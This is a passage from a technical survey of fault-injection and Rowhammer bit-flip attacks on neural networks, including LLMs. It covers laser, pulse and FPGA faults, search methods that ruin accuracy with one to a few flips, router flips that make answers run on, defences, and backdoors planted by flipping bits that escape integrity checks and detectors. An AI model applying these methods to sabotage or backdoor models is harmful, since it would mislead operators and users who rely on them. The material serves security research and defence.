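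### Skipped instructions

In 2018, Breier and colleagues used a laser to attack an 8-bit ATmega328P microcontroller running a network with random weights, 12 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. The chip was 3 millimetres square, and the part that responded to the laser measured about 50 by 70 micrometres.

Besides forcing the ReLU function to zero, the researchers attacked the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). One pulse made the chip skip the instruction that negates x, so it computed 1/(1 + e^x), which equals 1 − σ(x). As a result, a neuron produced 0.1 instead of 0.9. The same fault reversed the sign of the tanh function. Pulses aimed at softmax, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities, caused only missing or invalid outputs.

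Each pulse affected one neuron. To estimate the effect on a useful network, the team simulated the same faults in handwritten-digit classifiers. To succeed more than 50% of the time, an attacker had to fault at least half the neurons in the last hidden layer if they used sigmoid or tanh, and three-quarters if they used ReLU. Causing one wrong answer would therefore take many well-timed pulses.

Later attacks on softmax needed far fewer faults. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 attack in which Fukuda and colleagues used a clock glitch to end the softmax loop after the first class. The other outputs stayed at zero, so the network assigned every input to the first class. Lee and colleagues carried out a similar attack in 2025 on an ARM Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller. No weight changed,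 so a proof that the network tolerates flipped weights would not cover this fault.

### Weights that change only while the processor reads them

Dumont and colleagues used bit-sets to attack the weights themselves, on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller with 8-bit weights in flash. The memory delivers 32 bits, or four weights, at a time, and each of the 32 bit positions has its own line running through the array. Moving the laser spot across these lines selects the bit position, and the timing of the pulse selects the word. The attacker can choose both the weight and the bit, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to use whichever cells are weak. However, a laser fixed on one spot can reach only one weight in every four.

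The main target was a digit classifier with 620 parameters and 92% accuracy. The team adapted a published bit-search algorithm to faults that set bits to 1, and it selected the sign bits of the second weight in each word. Five of these faults, affecting about 0.1% of the network's bits, cut accuracy to 39%. Ten cut it to 25%, and further faults did no more harm. The measured results closely followed the simulation. Changing a sign bit from 0 to 1 subtracts 128Δ from the weight, so every effective fault lowered its weight.

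This network is fully connected and uses each weight once per input. A run with five bit-sets therefore computes exactly f_θ′, where θ′ is θ with those five bits changed, so a proof that the network tolerates any five flips would cover it. Such a proof might not cover the same attack on a convolutional network, which uses each weight many times per input, because a pulse may corrupt only one of those uses.

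The fault leaves no trace in the flash because it does not change the charge in the cell. The wrong value appears first in the circuit that senses the current, then in a register and a temporary location in SRAM, where the next weight overwrites it. An investigator who reads the flash after the attack gets the original bits, and their hash matches. A hash check just before inference would also pass if the attacker fires the laser only when the network reads the weights.

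To catch a fault that corrupts a value as it is fetched, a program has to check the copy that the arithmetic will use. Hommes and colleagues tested such a check on a routine that copies input data. The check loads each value twice, masks the two copies with different random numbers, compares them, and verifies the result after storing it. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none caused an undetected error. Two faults that corrupt both copies in the same way could still go undetected, and the extra loads take time.

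Faults that force bits to 1 can also reveal the weights. If such a fault changes the network's output, the bit must have been 0. In a simulation on a network with 109,000 parameters, Dumont's team recovered 91.9% of the weights' leading bits this way, enough to train a substitute model. An attacker could use the substitute to help choose which bits to fault.

### FPGAs shared between users

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the user can configure, and cloud companies rent them out to speed up neural networks. In 2020, Liu, Chang, Zhang and Lou used clock glitches to corrupt the multiply-and-add units of a network running on an FPGA, causing misclassifications. In *DeepStrike* (2021), Luo, Gongye and colleagues criticise this attack for assuming full knowledge of the model and its implementation.

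One attack assumes that two customers share an FPGA. The attacker's circuits all switch on together, drawing enough power to lower the voltage across the chip. Another circuit senses small voltage changes, which reveal the kind of layer the victim is running. The attacker doesn't need to touch the chip, know the weights, or see the victim's inputs and outputs.

The team tested this attack, which corrupts the arithmetic but leaves the stored weights intact, on a small digit classifier with 96.17% accuracy. Causing 4,500 voltage drops of 10 nanoseconds each during the most sensitive layer lowered accuracy by only 14%. Separate tests of the arithmetic units help explain why. Some faults repeated the previous result, and the correct one appeared a cycle later, so a long sum could absorb much of the error.

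In *Deep-Dup*, Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020) did far more damage with far fewer faults by attacking weights in transit from external memory to the FPGA. The weights arrive in packages, one per clock cycle. A voltage drop delays a package, but the clock circuits have a separate supply and keep time. The receiver then samples the late package twice, and the second copy replaces the next package. The FPGA therefore computes with the wrong weights even though those in external memory are still correct.

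| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Duplicated packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 70.79% | 0.19% | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.35% | 0.18% | 106 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.97% | 0.19% | 175 |

These counts are the best of three runs in which the attacker had full knowledge of the model and used a search algorithm to choose which packages to duplicate. On another network, VGG-11, 100 random duplications lowered accuracy from 90.23% to 90.04%, while 77 chosen ones lowered it to 10.94%. An attacker who could see only the model's outputs also succeeded, by trying faults on the running system and keeping the most harmful. With this method, 30 duplications cut an object detector's average precision from 0.428 to 0.06.

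A duplication can change every bit in which two neighbouring packages differ, so one fault may exceed a tolerance of a few flips. Keeping the most sensitive layers permanently on the chip avoids transferring them, but FPGAs have too little memory for a whole large model. Protecting three layers of ResNet-20 in this way raised the number of duplications an attacker needed to make the model misclassify one class of images from 14 to 29.

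Both teams imitated a shared cloud FPGA on a single development board. Rakin and colleagues acknowledged that cloud providers did not yet let several customers use one FPGA at the same time, so they were describing a future risk.

### Electromagnetic pulses on memory and accelerators

In 2026, Breier, Kučerák and Hou measured what one electromagnetic pulse does to stored weights. They loaded 4-megabyte pieces of four image classifiers into an SRAM chip, fired one pulse, read the memory back and ran the altered network on a separate GPU. On average, the pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or 2 to 2.5 million. Whole rows took on the same value, and the pattern recurred on different days. Proofs that a network tolerates a handful of flips don't cover a fault this large, but comparing the memory with the original data would reveal it.

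The number format and the position of the damage both affected the outcome. For VGG-11, which had about 68% accuracy before the pulse, the results were:

| Format | Pulse on first piece | Middle piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| 8-bit integer | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |

About 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in each piece became "not a number", which makes every sum that includes it "not a number" too. Integers can't take this value, and the team recommends the 8-bit format for its resilience. But VGG-11 has one very large layer in the middle, so the pulse altered well under 1% of that layer's weights. When the pulse hit the small early layers, the 8-bit network failed as completely as the 32-bit one.

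The same three researchers, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), then attacked a finished product in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, firing single pulses at a USB accelerator running ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or VGG-11. At a sensitive spot they had located beforehand, 18% to 31% of pulses cut accuracy to below 5%, and the accelerator kept returning wrong answers without reporting an error until the researchers reloaded the model. Another 12% to 40% made it hang or fail visibly.

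Pulses fired before inference, while the stick held a loaded model but was otherwise idle, caused lasting collapses at similar rates. A check at loading time would have missed these faults because they occurred after the model was loaded. Location mattered a great deal, since only three of 2,750 pulses fired at random positions around an idle stick caused a collapse. The attacker also had little control over the result. In 12 of the 22 collapses that the team examined closely, the model assigned every image to a single class, but that class varied between collapses even when the pulse settings stayed the same.

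Kučerák and colleagues could not tell whether the pulses had corrupted the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings. The stick provides no way to read its weights back, so an owner could not compare them with the file to find out. The results come from a single stick, and the team did not run an equally long test without pulses to rule out other causes. Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time, which rules out permanent damage.

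### A fault as the trigger of a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues used faults to obtain a chosen output. Their attacker plants a backdoor before deployment by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. A particular wrong value inside the network then triggers the backdoor. In one version, it activates when a certain byte in the output of the second convolutional layer becomes 127, and a physical fault on a Cortex-M4 produces that value.

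Electromagnetic pulses produced the required value in 17.8% of attempts on a digit classifier and 5.8% on a classifier of small colour photographs. Every successful attempt made the network output the attacker's chosen class. Voltage glitches worked in nearly every attempt, but on a different board with a slower clock, so the rates do not fairly compare the two methods. Four standard backdoor detectors missed the backdoor in the photograph classifier, mainly because most of them look for triggers in the input.

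The running weights match the stored ones throughout this attack, so they pass every integrity check. A verifier could also correctly prove that the network meets its specification, if no input in X produces the trigger value by itself. But the proof would assume a computation without faults, so it would not apply to a run in which the attacker injects even one.

### Access, precision, persistence and cost

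| Method | Access | Precision | What changes, and for how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | opened chip | single bits or instructions | stored bits in SRAM until overwritten; in flash, only the fetched copy | high: specialised laboratory equipment |
| Electromagnetic pulse | coil close to the chip | from one byte to millions of bits | one computation, or memory until overwritten or reloaded | moderate: commercial pulse generator |
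| Voltage glitch | supply line, or power-management software on some processors | fine in time, poor in space | usually one computation or read | low |
| Clock glitch | clock signal, or power-management software on some processors | fine in time, more predictable than voltage | usually one computation or read | low, but the clock may be hard to reach |
| Voltage drop on a shared FPGA | part of the same FPGA | one layer or one package of weights | one computation, or the on-chip copy until the next transfer | rent, with no special equipment |

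The microcontroller experiments were precise partly because they were done in a laboratory, where Breier's, Dumont's and Hommes's teams all changed the program so that the chip sent a signal when the targeted operation began. A real attacker would have to infer that moment, for example from the chip's power consumption, and would probably practise on an identical chip first. In the attacks on shared FPGAs, the attacker used the voltage sensor to time the faults. The pulses on the Intel stick needed almost no timing, since they could cause a collapse even when the device was idle.

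## Finding the few bits that ruin a model's accuracy

An attacker who can flip only a few bits of a quantised network needs a good search to choose them, because random flips rarely do harm. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights, and its accuracy fell by about 0.6%. When they chose the bits with a search algorithm, 13 flips reduced the same network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

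The harm from a flip depends on two quantities. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. If a flip changes a weight w by a small amount δ, the loss changes by roughly

(∂L/∂w) × δ.

The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how strongly the loss L depends on a weight w, and it is close to zero for most weights in a trained network. The change in the weight, δ, depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit weight, flipping one of the five lowest bits changes the weight by at most 16 steps of size Δ, about an eighth of the layer's largest weight. A random flip usually hits a low bit, a weight that barely affects the loss, or both.

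### Progressive bit search

Rakin and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Let B be the network's stored weight bits, x a sample of inputs and t the outputs that the intact network gives for them. The attacker looks for altered bits B̂ that maximise

L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t),

where B̂ differs from B in at most N places. Because t comes from the network itself, the attacker needs some typical images but no correct labels. Trying every combination is hopeless, since ResNet-18 has about 4 × 10^15 possible pairs of flips alone.

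Their progressive bit search picks one flip at a time. It first calculates the derivative of the loss for every bit. From the formula for an 8-bit weight, the derivative for bit b_i is 2^i × Δ × ∂L/∂w, or −128Δ × ∂L/∂w for the sign bit. If the derivative is positive, changing the bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss, and if it is negative, changing it from 1 to 0 should. The rule for the new bit is

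b̂ = b ⊕ m, with m = b ⊕ (sign(∂L/∂b)/2 + 1/2),

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. For a bit of 0 with a positive derivative, the bracket equals 1, so m is 1 and the bit flips. For a bit of 1 with a positive derivative, m is 0 and the bit stays as it is.

Within each layer, the search selects the bit whose derivative is largest in absolute value, flips it, measures the actual loss on the sample, and restores the bit. It then compares the layers, keeps the flip that raised the loss most, and starts again on the altered network. The search measures the loss because the derivative is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a sign bit is a large change. Recalculating the derivatives after each kept flip lets the search find bits that do harm only in combination with earlier flips.

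Each round takes one derivative calculation, plus one trial per layer. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers of weights, so 13 rounds need fewer than 300 trials. The table gives the results for 8-bit networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing scores 0.1%. The flip counts are medians of five runs, each with a different sample of 256 images.

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips to fall below 0.2% |
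|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.13% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.50% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.13% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.84% | 11 |

All these flips were simulated. The number of flips needed can depend heavily on the sample. In five runs on an 8-bit ResNet-32 trained on small photographs, it ranged from 8 to 31.

Rakin and colleagues suggest that errors in early layers do more harm because they grow as they pass through later ones. In VGG-16, another image classifier, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, about chance for ten classes, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.61%. They caution that this explanation may not hold for every architecture. In ResNets, the search spread its flips fairly evenly across the layers.

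### Single flips in floating-point models

Rakin and colleagues concentrated on quantised networks because floating-point ones were too easy to attack. In their simulation, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight broke ResNet-18. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues measured how common vulnerable weights are in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping a single bit in it could remove more than a tenth of the model's original accuracy.

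"Terminal Brain Damage" tested the effect of flipping each bit of every weight in eight small digit classifiers. The same test on VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, would have taken about 942 days, so for the ImageNet models the paper sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The share is close to half because of the activation function. A positive weight that becomes enormous usually produces an enormous positive value that overwhelms the others, but a negative weight that becomes enormous usually produces a negative value, which ReLU replaces with zero. The remaining model used PReLU, which lets negative values through, and 99% of its weights were vulnerable. In the five models for which Hong and colleagues counted the flip directions, every damaging flip went from 0 to 1.

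The chance that a random flip does serious damage is much lower than these shares, because the flip must also hit the right bit within a parameter. For VGG-16, Hong and colleagues estimate this chance as at least 42.1% divided by the 32 bits in each parameter, or about 1.3%. At that rate, an attacker who cannot choose which bits to flip needs about 53 flips for a 50% chance of success.

Hong and colleagues started with physical attacks on their own memory, but decided that the results would be hard to generalise. They instead tested this blind attack by simulating Rowhammer with a published database of weak cells in 12 memory set-ups. Out of 25 attempts per set-up against VGG-16, an average of 15.6 did serious damage, though one set-up gave 24 successes and another only one. Only six of the 300 attempts crashed the program.

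### Physical flips in computers and GPUs

A Rowhammer attacker can flip only the harmful bits that lie on weak memory cells. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, built this limit into the search and then physically flipped the bits on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. They first mapped about 600,000 weak cells in a 4-gigabyte module, which took about five hours per bank. The search then considered only bits that could be placed on a cell that flips in the required direction, and took about 120 seconds to produce one candidate set.

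All 12 of the 8-bit models tested, which classified images or spoken commands, fell to roughly chance accuracy or below after 2 to 24 flips. The physical stage of the attack took less than ten minutes each time. It had to be precise, because additional flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage. MobileNet-V2 needed only two flips to drop from 72.01% accuracy to 0.19%. The Deep-Dup attack on FPGAs also ruined this architecture, by duplicating a single package of weights.

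Yao and colleagues simulated memory less prone to bit flips by keeping only 0.1% of the weak cells they had mapped. The attack still succeeded on AlexNet and VGG-11 but fell short on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. ResNet-20 is so small that few of its bits could be matched to the remaining cells.

Their ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in the earlier simulation. The memory limit may explain little of that gap, since removing it for ResNet-20 saved only one flip out of 21. The number of flips seems to depend on the trained weights and the details of the search, so it isn't fixed for a given architecture.

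In 2025, Lin and colleagues used GPUHammer to physically flip bits in floating-point weights, where one flip is enough to ruin a model's accuracy. ResNet50's accuracy collapsed, which was typical of the five FP16 models they tested. The table shows the lowest accuracy in 50 attempts for each weak cell. For the two mantissa cells, it shows only the lower of their two results.

| Network | Before | First exponent cell | Second exponent cell | Mantissa cells |
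|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.12% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% | 69.84% |

Fifty attempts took about half an hour per model, so the eight that usually sufficed would take about five minutes.

GPUHammer found only eight weak cells, so it could hardly have produced a chain of flips like DeepHammer's. GPUThor later found 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the same kind of card, close to the figure of about 150,000 for Yao and colleagues' module. A shortage of weak cells therefore no longer protects quantised models on such a card, though ECC would still correct isolated flips.

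### Language models

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as these image classifiers, and some early evidence suggested that each weight therefore matters less. In a 2025 experiment, Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 sign bits in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and it still scored 94% at judging whether film reviews were positive.

*AttentionBreaker* (Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search, run in software, to choose which bits to flip. The search first narrows the model down to a small set of sensitive weights. It then starts from many candidate sets of flips, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that do the most harm with the fewest flips. According to the paper, three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0%.

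Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number to one. They score each weight by

|∂L/∂w| × max |δ|,

where the maximum covers only flips that leave the weight between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and one of them is 0.5. Flipping its top exponent bit would give 32,768, which the rule excludes, so the largest allowed change comes from the sign bit. This restriction avoids the extreme values that make a program fail with numerical errors.

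The search is also fast because no allowed change can exceed the layer's range. It sorts each layer's weights by derivative and skips the rest of the layer once the derivative times the range falls below the hundredth-best score so far. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to calculate from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The search then tests the 100 best-scoring flips on 100 questions each. The whole process took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

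Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and on film reviews, using simulated flips. In the 16-bit floating-point format BF16, a single flip reduced accuracy to zero in all 14 cases. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 50% on the film reviews, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. Flips chosen using MMLU questions also damaged other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 23% to zero on arithmetic word problems and from 79% to 32% on easy science questions.

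The drop from three flips to one shows that all these experiments can establish that a certain number of flips is enough to ruin a model, but not that the model would survive fewer. A defender who tested LLaMA3-8B only with the evolutionary search might have concluded that it could tolerate two flips. The comparison slightly favours Guo and colleagues, who could also flip bits in the few values left in 16-bit format, but on Llama 3.1 8B they needed only one flip even without those.

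These searches all use sample inputs and the model's derivatives. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing which sign bits to flip without data or optimisation, which would greatly reduce the preparation an attacker needs.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, looked for dangerous bits in GGUF files, a popular format that stores a language model's weights and settings together. They measured a bit's importance by how much flipping it changed the model's next-word probabilities, averaged over many inputs. After two rounds of filtering, they kept 15 bits: five that caused factual errors, five that weakened reasoning and five that led to harmful answers. Average accuracy was 5.2% with flips from the last group, compared with 57.3% for 15 randomly chosen bits. Flips in the file's header or metadata reduced accuracy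 to zero, presumably because the model no longer loaded.

Yan and colleagues also report a physical attack in which a program on the victim's computer flipped one chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds, reducing accuracy from 73.5% to zero. They give an attack frequency of 464.3 times per second, presumably meaning bursts of accesses. Single row activations at that rate would total only about 30 in a 64-millisecond refresh window, and Rowhammer needs thousands. Because the meaning of the frequency is uncertain, this result is harder to assess than DeepHammer's or GPUHammer's.

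*SilentStriker* (2025) criticizes the evolutionary search because its flips reduce the model's score to zero and turn its output into gibberish, which is easy to notice. It instead looks for flips that make answers wrong but leave them fluent.

### Answers that do not end

Some attacks leave the answers mostly usable but make them much longer, which raises the customer's bill. *BitHydra* (2025) chooses which bits to flip by solving a binary optimisation problem, and reports that 98% to 100% of answers reached the maximum length.

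The Groundhog attack of Lin and colleagues, a different team from GPUHammer's, applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The team suspected that certain experts specialise in ending an answer. For each expert they calculated

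τ = (share of end-of-answer tokens that use the expert) − (share of other tokens that use it).

A high τ means that an expert is mostly active when the model is about to stop. The attack flips bits in the router's weights so that these experts score lower and the router stops choosing them. To find the bits, the team ran the model once, saved the router's inputs, and recalculated only the scores for each possible flip. The search took 16.4 seconds per expert, and the attack typically flipped three bits per expert.

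The team simulated the flips and capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so "infinite" generation here means reaching the cap. On a task that asks for the topic of a news item, attacking experts across all layers gave:

| Model | Experts attacked | Increase in answer length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
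| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |

The percentages look enormous partly because the normal answer is so short. An answer that grows from one token to the cap has increased by over 100,000%. The attack worked best on Mixtral, where it made answers about 26 times as long with little loss of accuracy, but it took 111 flips. DeepSeek's longer answers were mostly wrong, which a customer would soon notice. On longer tasks the effect was often smaller. The same flips lengthened Mixtral's answers to reading-comprehension questions by only 48%.

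In GPT-OSS, the team flipped bits in the router's separate bias values. Every figure reported for this attack matches the one from an experiment in which the team switched the experts off by hand, so the bias flips may have disabled the experts completely. The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, also comes from switching experts off by hand, as do its results on coding agents and on models that reason before answering.

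A provider can limit the cost of each request by capping the length of answers, but that would not repair the router.

### Quantisation, clipping and training as defences

Quantisation seems to protect a network with little loss of accuracy, since no single flip can make an 8-bit weight enormous. When Hong and colleagues converted a digit classifier to 8 bits, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 49% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 99.24% to 99.03%. Quantisation lowered the accuracy of Rakin and colleagues' ImageNet models by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

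Progressive bit search showed that this protection only raises the number of flips an attacker needs from one to about a dozen. Using even fewer bits per weight did not clearly help. ResNet-20 withstood 7 to 17 flips with 8-bit weights and 7 to 12 with 4-bit weights.

For language models, 8-bit weights helped even less. A single flip still succeeded in 11 of Guo and colleagues' 14 cases, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. The quantisation software they used leaves biases and some other small tensors in 16-bit format. When the attack could target these as well, one flip was enough in every case. Abumandour and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in the 32-bit biases of quantised networks.

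Quantisation made the dangerous bits rarer. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the search found 52 bits in the BF16 weights that could each ruin the model's accuracy alone, but only two in the 8-bit weights. A Rowhammer attacker must place one of these bits on a weak memory cell, so they would have far fewer chances against the 8-bit model. However, the search tests only 100 candidates in each round, so it may have missed some.

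Binarisation goes further and reduces each weight to −1 or +1, so a flip can only reverse its sign. Hong and colleagues' binarised digit classifier scored 98.39%, about 0.9 percentage points below the original, and 1% of its weights were still vulnerable. Most of those were in the first and last layers, and their binarisation method does not binarise the first layer. They tested only single flips on this small network, so the result does not show how a binarised model would fare against a search for several flips.

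Clipping instead limits the values that pass between layers. ReLU6, for example, works like ReLU but never outputs more than 6, so an enormous weight cannot produce an enormous signal. A digit classifier trained with it from the start had 1.4% vulnerable weights instead of 50.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Adding it to finished ImageNet models was costly, but setting a separate cap for each layer, at the highest value seen in normal use, avoided most of the cost:

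| Network | Cap | Accuracy | Vulnerable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | none | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet | 6 | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| AlexNet | set per layer | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| VGG16 | none | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG16 | 6 | 38.58% | 11.67% |
| VGG16 | set per layer | 64.28% | 12.14% |

The last layer remains exposed because it has no ReLU to replace. These tests also covered only single flips. An operator could also reject any weight outside its layer's usual range, which would catch most flips in the top exponent bit. Guo and colleagues' flips would pass this check because their search considers only changes that stay within the range.

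Training networks to resist chosen flips has had little success. Rakin and colleagues trained a network on both its normal loss and its loss after one harmful flip, which they chose anew for each batch of images. The network was no more robust, which they attribute to the size of the search space. Training can harden a network against some flips, but others remain among its 93 million bits. Training with random bit errors is meant to prepare a network for faults that nobody has chosen.

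Making the network larger helped somewhat. Yao and colleagues doubled the width of ResNet-20, and its accuracy was 14.19% after 30 bit flips, whereas the original's had fallen to 10.92% after 21. The wider model takes more memory and computation.

If a defender protects only the most dangerous bits, an attacker can find others. Yao and colleagues simulated this defense on VGG-16 by running the search, marking the bits it found as unflippable, and running it again. After ten rounds, the attack was still about as effective as at the start. In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found many of the critical bits in one weight matrix of a single layer. When they excluded that matrix, the search found 18 other bits that could each ruin the model, most of them in the corresponding matrix of the previous layer.

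## Flipping bits to plant backdoors or steer outputs

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants a set of bit flips that makes the network give a chosen output on triggered inputs and behave normally on all others. Finding such a set is harder than finding flips that ruin accuracy, and for several years researchers measured progress by how few flips the backdoor needed.

### Two losses and a limit on flips

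Let x_i be sample inputs with correct labels y_i, let t be the class the attacker wants, and let Δx be the trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to an input. B is again the network's stored weight bits and B̂ the altered ones. The attacker looks for the B̂ and Δx that minimise

Σ_i [(1 − α) × ℓ(f(x_i; B̂), y_i) + α × ℓ(f(x_i + Δx; B̂), t)],

where B̂ differs from B in at most N places and Δx changes no pixel by more than ε. With ℓ as the loss, the first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs, and the second rewards the answer t on triggered ones. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance: a high value gives a more reliable backdoor and a less accurate model.

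This is the objective that Tol and colleagues use, with the limit on flips written out. Their paper prints a maximisation over Δx, but that would select the least effective trigger, and they say they aim to optimise the trigger and the weights together. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the trigger with the weights fixed, then ranks the weights by the gradient of the combined loss and changes the highest-ranked ones. Optimising both together takes fewer flips because the trigger can be designed to activate a few particular neurons, so only the weights that carry those neurons' signals need to change.

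### From 84 flips to one

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the Targeted Bit Trojan in *TBT* (2019). The method uses gradients to find the neurons that matter most to the target class, and designs a trigger that makes them produce large outputs. It then searches for weight bits to flip so that those outputs make the network choose the target class. After 84 flips among 88 million bits, a ResNet-18 assigned that class to 92% of test images containing the trigger. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that most of these studies use. Roy and colleagues report that ProFlip, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, needed 12 flips. Both methods assumed that an attacker could flip any bit.

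Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. Their attack, OneFlip, targets models with 32-bit floating-point weights. It changes a weight in the last layer, where a class's score is a sum of neuron outputs, each multiplied by a weight. For example, a neuron might normally output about 0.1 and have a weight of 0.75 for the target class. Flipping one of the lower exponent bits doubles the weight to 1.5. On an ordinary image, this raises the neuron's contribution to the score from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely changes the model's answer.

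If the trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, the neuron contributes 15 to the target class. It also feeds every other class, but trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so no other class gains more than about 10 from it. Without the flip, the target class would have gained only 7.5, and another class could easily have overtaken it.

The choice of bit matters because most flips change a weight too much or too little. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.75 gives about 2.5 × 10^38, which wrecks the model, while flipping the second mantissa bit gives only 0.875. Flipping a lower exponent bit can raise a weight above 1 but never to 2 or more. In the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 789 of the 5,120 last-layer weights had a suitable bit pattern, with at least 69 for each class, so the attacker could target any class.

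OneFlip picks the weight first and designs the trigger afterwards, whereas many earlier attacks started from a fixed trigger. The triggered image is

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ,

where Δ is a pattern and the mask m sets how strongly it covers each pixel. The attacker searches for the m and Δ that excite the chosen neuron, with a penalty on the total size of m. A larger penalty makes the trigger harder to see but excites the neuron less.

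Li and colleagues also measured the trigger and the flip separately:

| Images | Network | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Success, trigger only | Success, flip only | Success, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | VGG-16 | 0.16 | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% |
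| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ViT-B-16 | 0.003 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% |

With the flip alone, the model assigns about the same share of images to the target class as it would without the attack, one in ten on CIFAR-10 and one in a thousand on ImageNet. The trigger alone is only slightly more effective. When Li and colleagues adapted the Targeted Bit Trojan to the same 32-bit models, it needed more than 2,000 flips.

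Further training by the operator weakens the attack but does not reliably stop it. After five more rounds of training, the average success rate across the prepared weight-trigger pairs fell to about 13% on CIFAR-10 and to between 1% and 5% on the other datasets, but the best pair still succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. An attacker who could not see the new weights would presumably have to find that pair by trial and error, making another physical flip for each attempt.

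*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) extends the one-flip backdoor to quantised networks. This paper and the OneFlip paper both report 22,918 weak cells on two machines, with the same split between the two flip directions, so their physical evidence almost certainly comes from the same memory. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk of OneFlip low because the attacker needs the model's weights and a program running on the same computer as the model.

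### Flips that a real chip can produce

The number of flips matters so much because each one has to coincide with a weak memory cell. Tol and colleagues worked out the odds for pages, the 4-kilobyte blocks in which an operating system hands out memory. If a page has n weak cells scattered at random among S = 32,768 bits, the chance that it can flip k chosen bits is roughly (n/S)^k. The chance that at least one of P pages can do so is then

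1 − (1 − (n/S)^k)^P.

For 128 megabytes of memory, P is also 32,768. With 34 weak cells per page, the attacker is almost certain to find a page for one chosen bit, but has a 3% chance for two bits in the same page and a 0.003% chance for three. The team found fewer weak cells than that in its 128-megabyte buffer (381,962, or about 12 per page), and at that density the chance for two bits would be about 0.4%.

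These odds rule out most earlier attacks, which according to Tol and colleagues changed only the last layer. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has 5,120 weights. At 8 bits each, they fill just over one memory page, so the dozens of bits to be flipped would all have to fall on weak cells in one or two pages. Tol and colleagues instead allowed one flip per page and spread the flips across all the layers.

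They then carried out what they describe as the first complete backdoor attack on real hardware. They flipped ten of the 2.2 million bits in a ResNet-20, planting a backdoor that worked on 92% of triggered images and left accuracy above 89%, according to the paper's abstract. The paper's list of contributions gives 94% and 91% instead.

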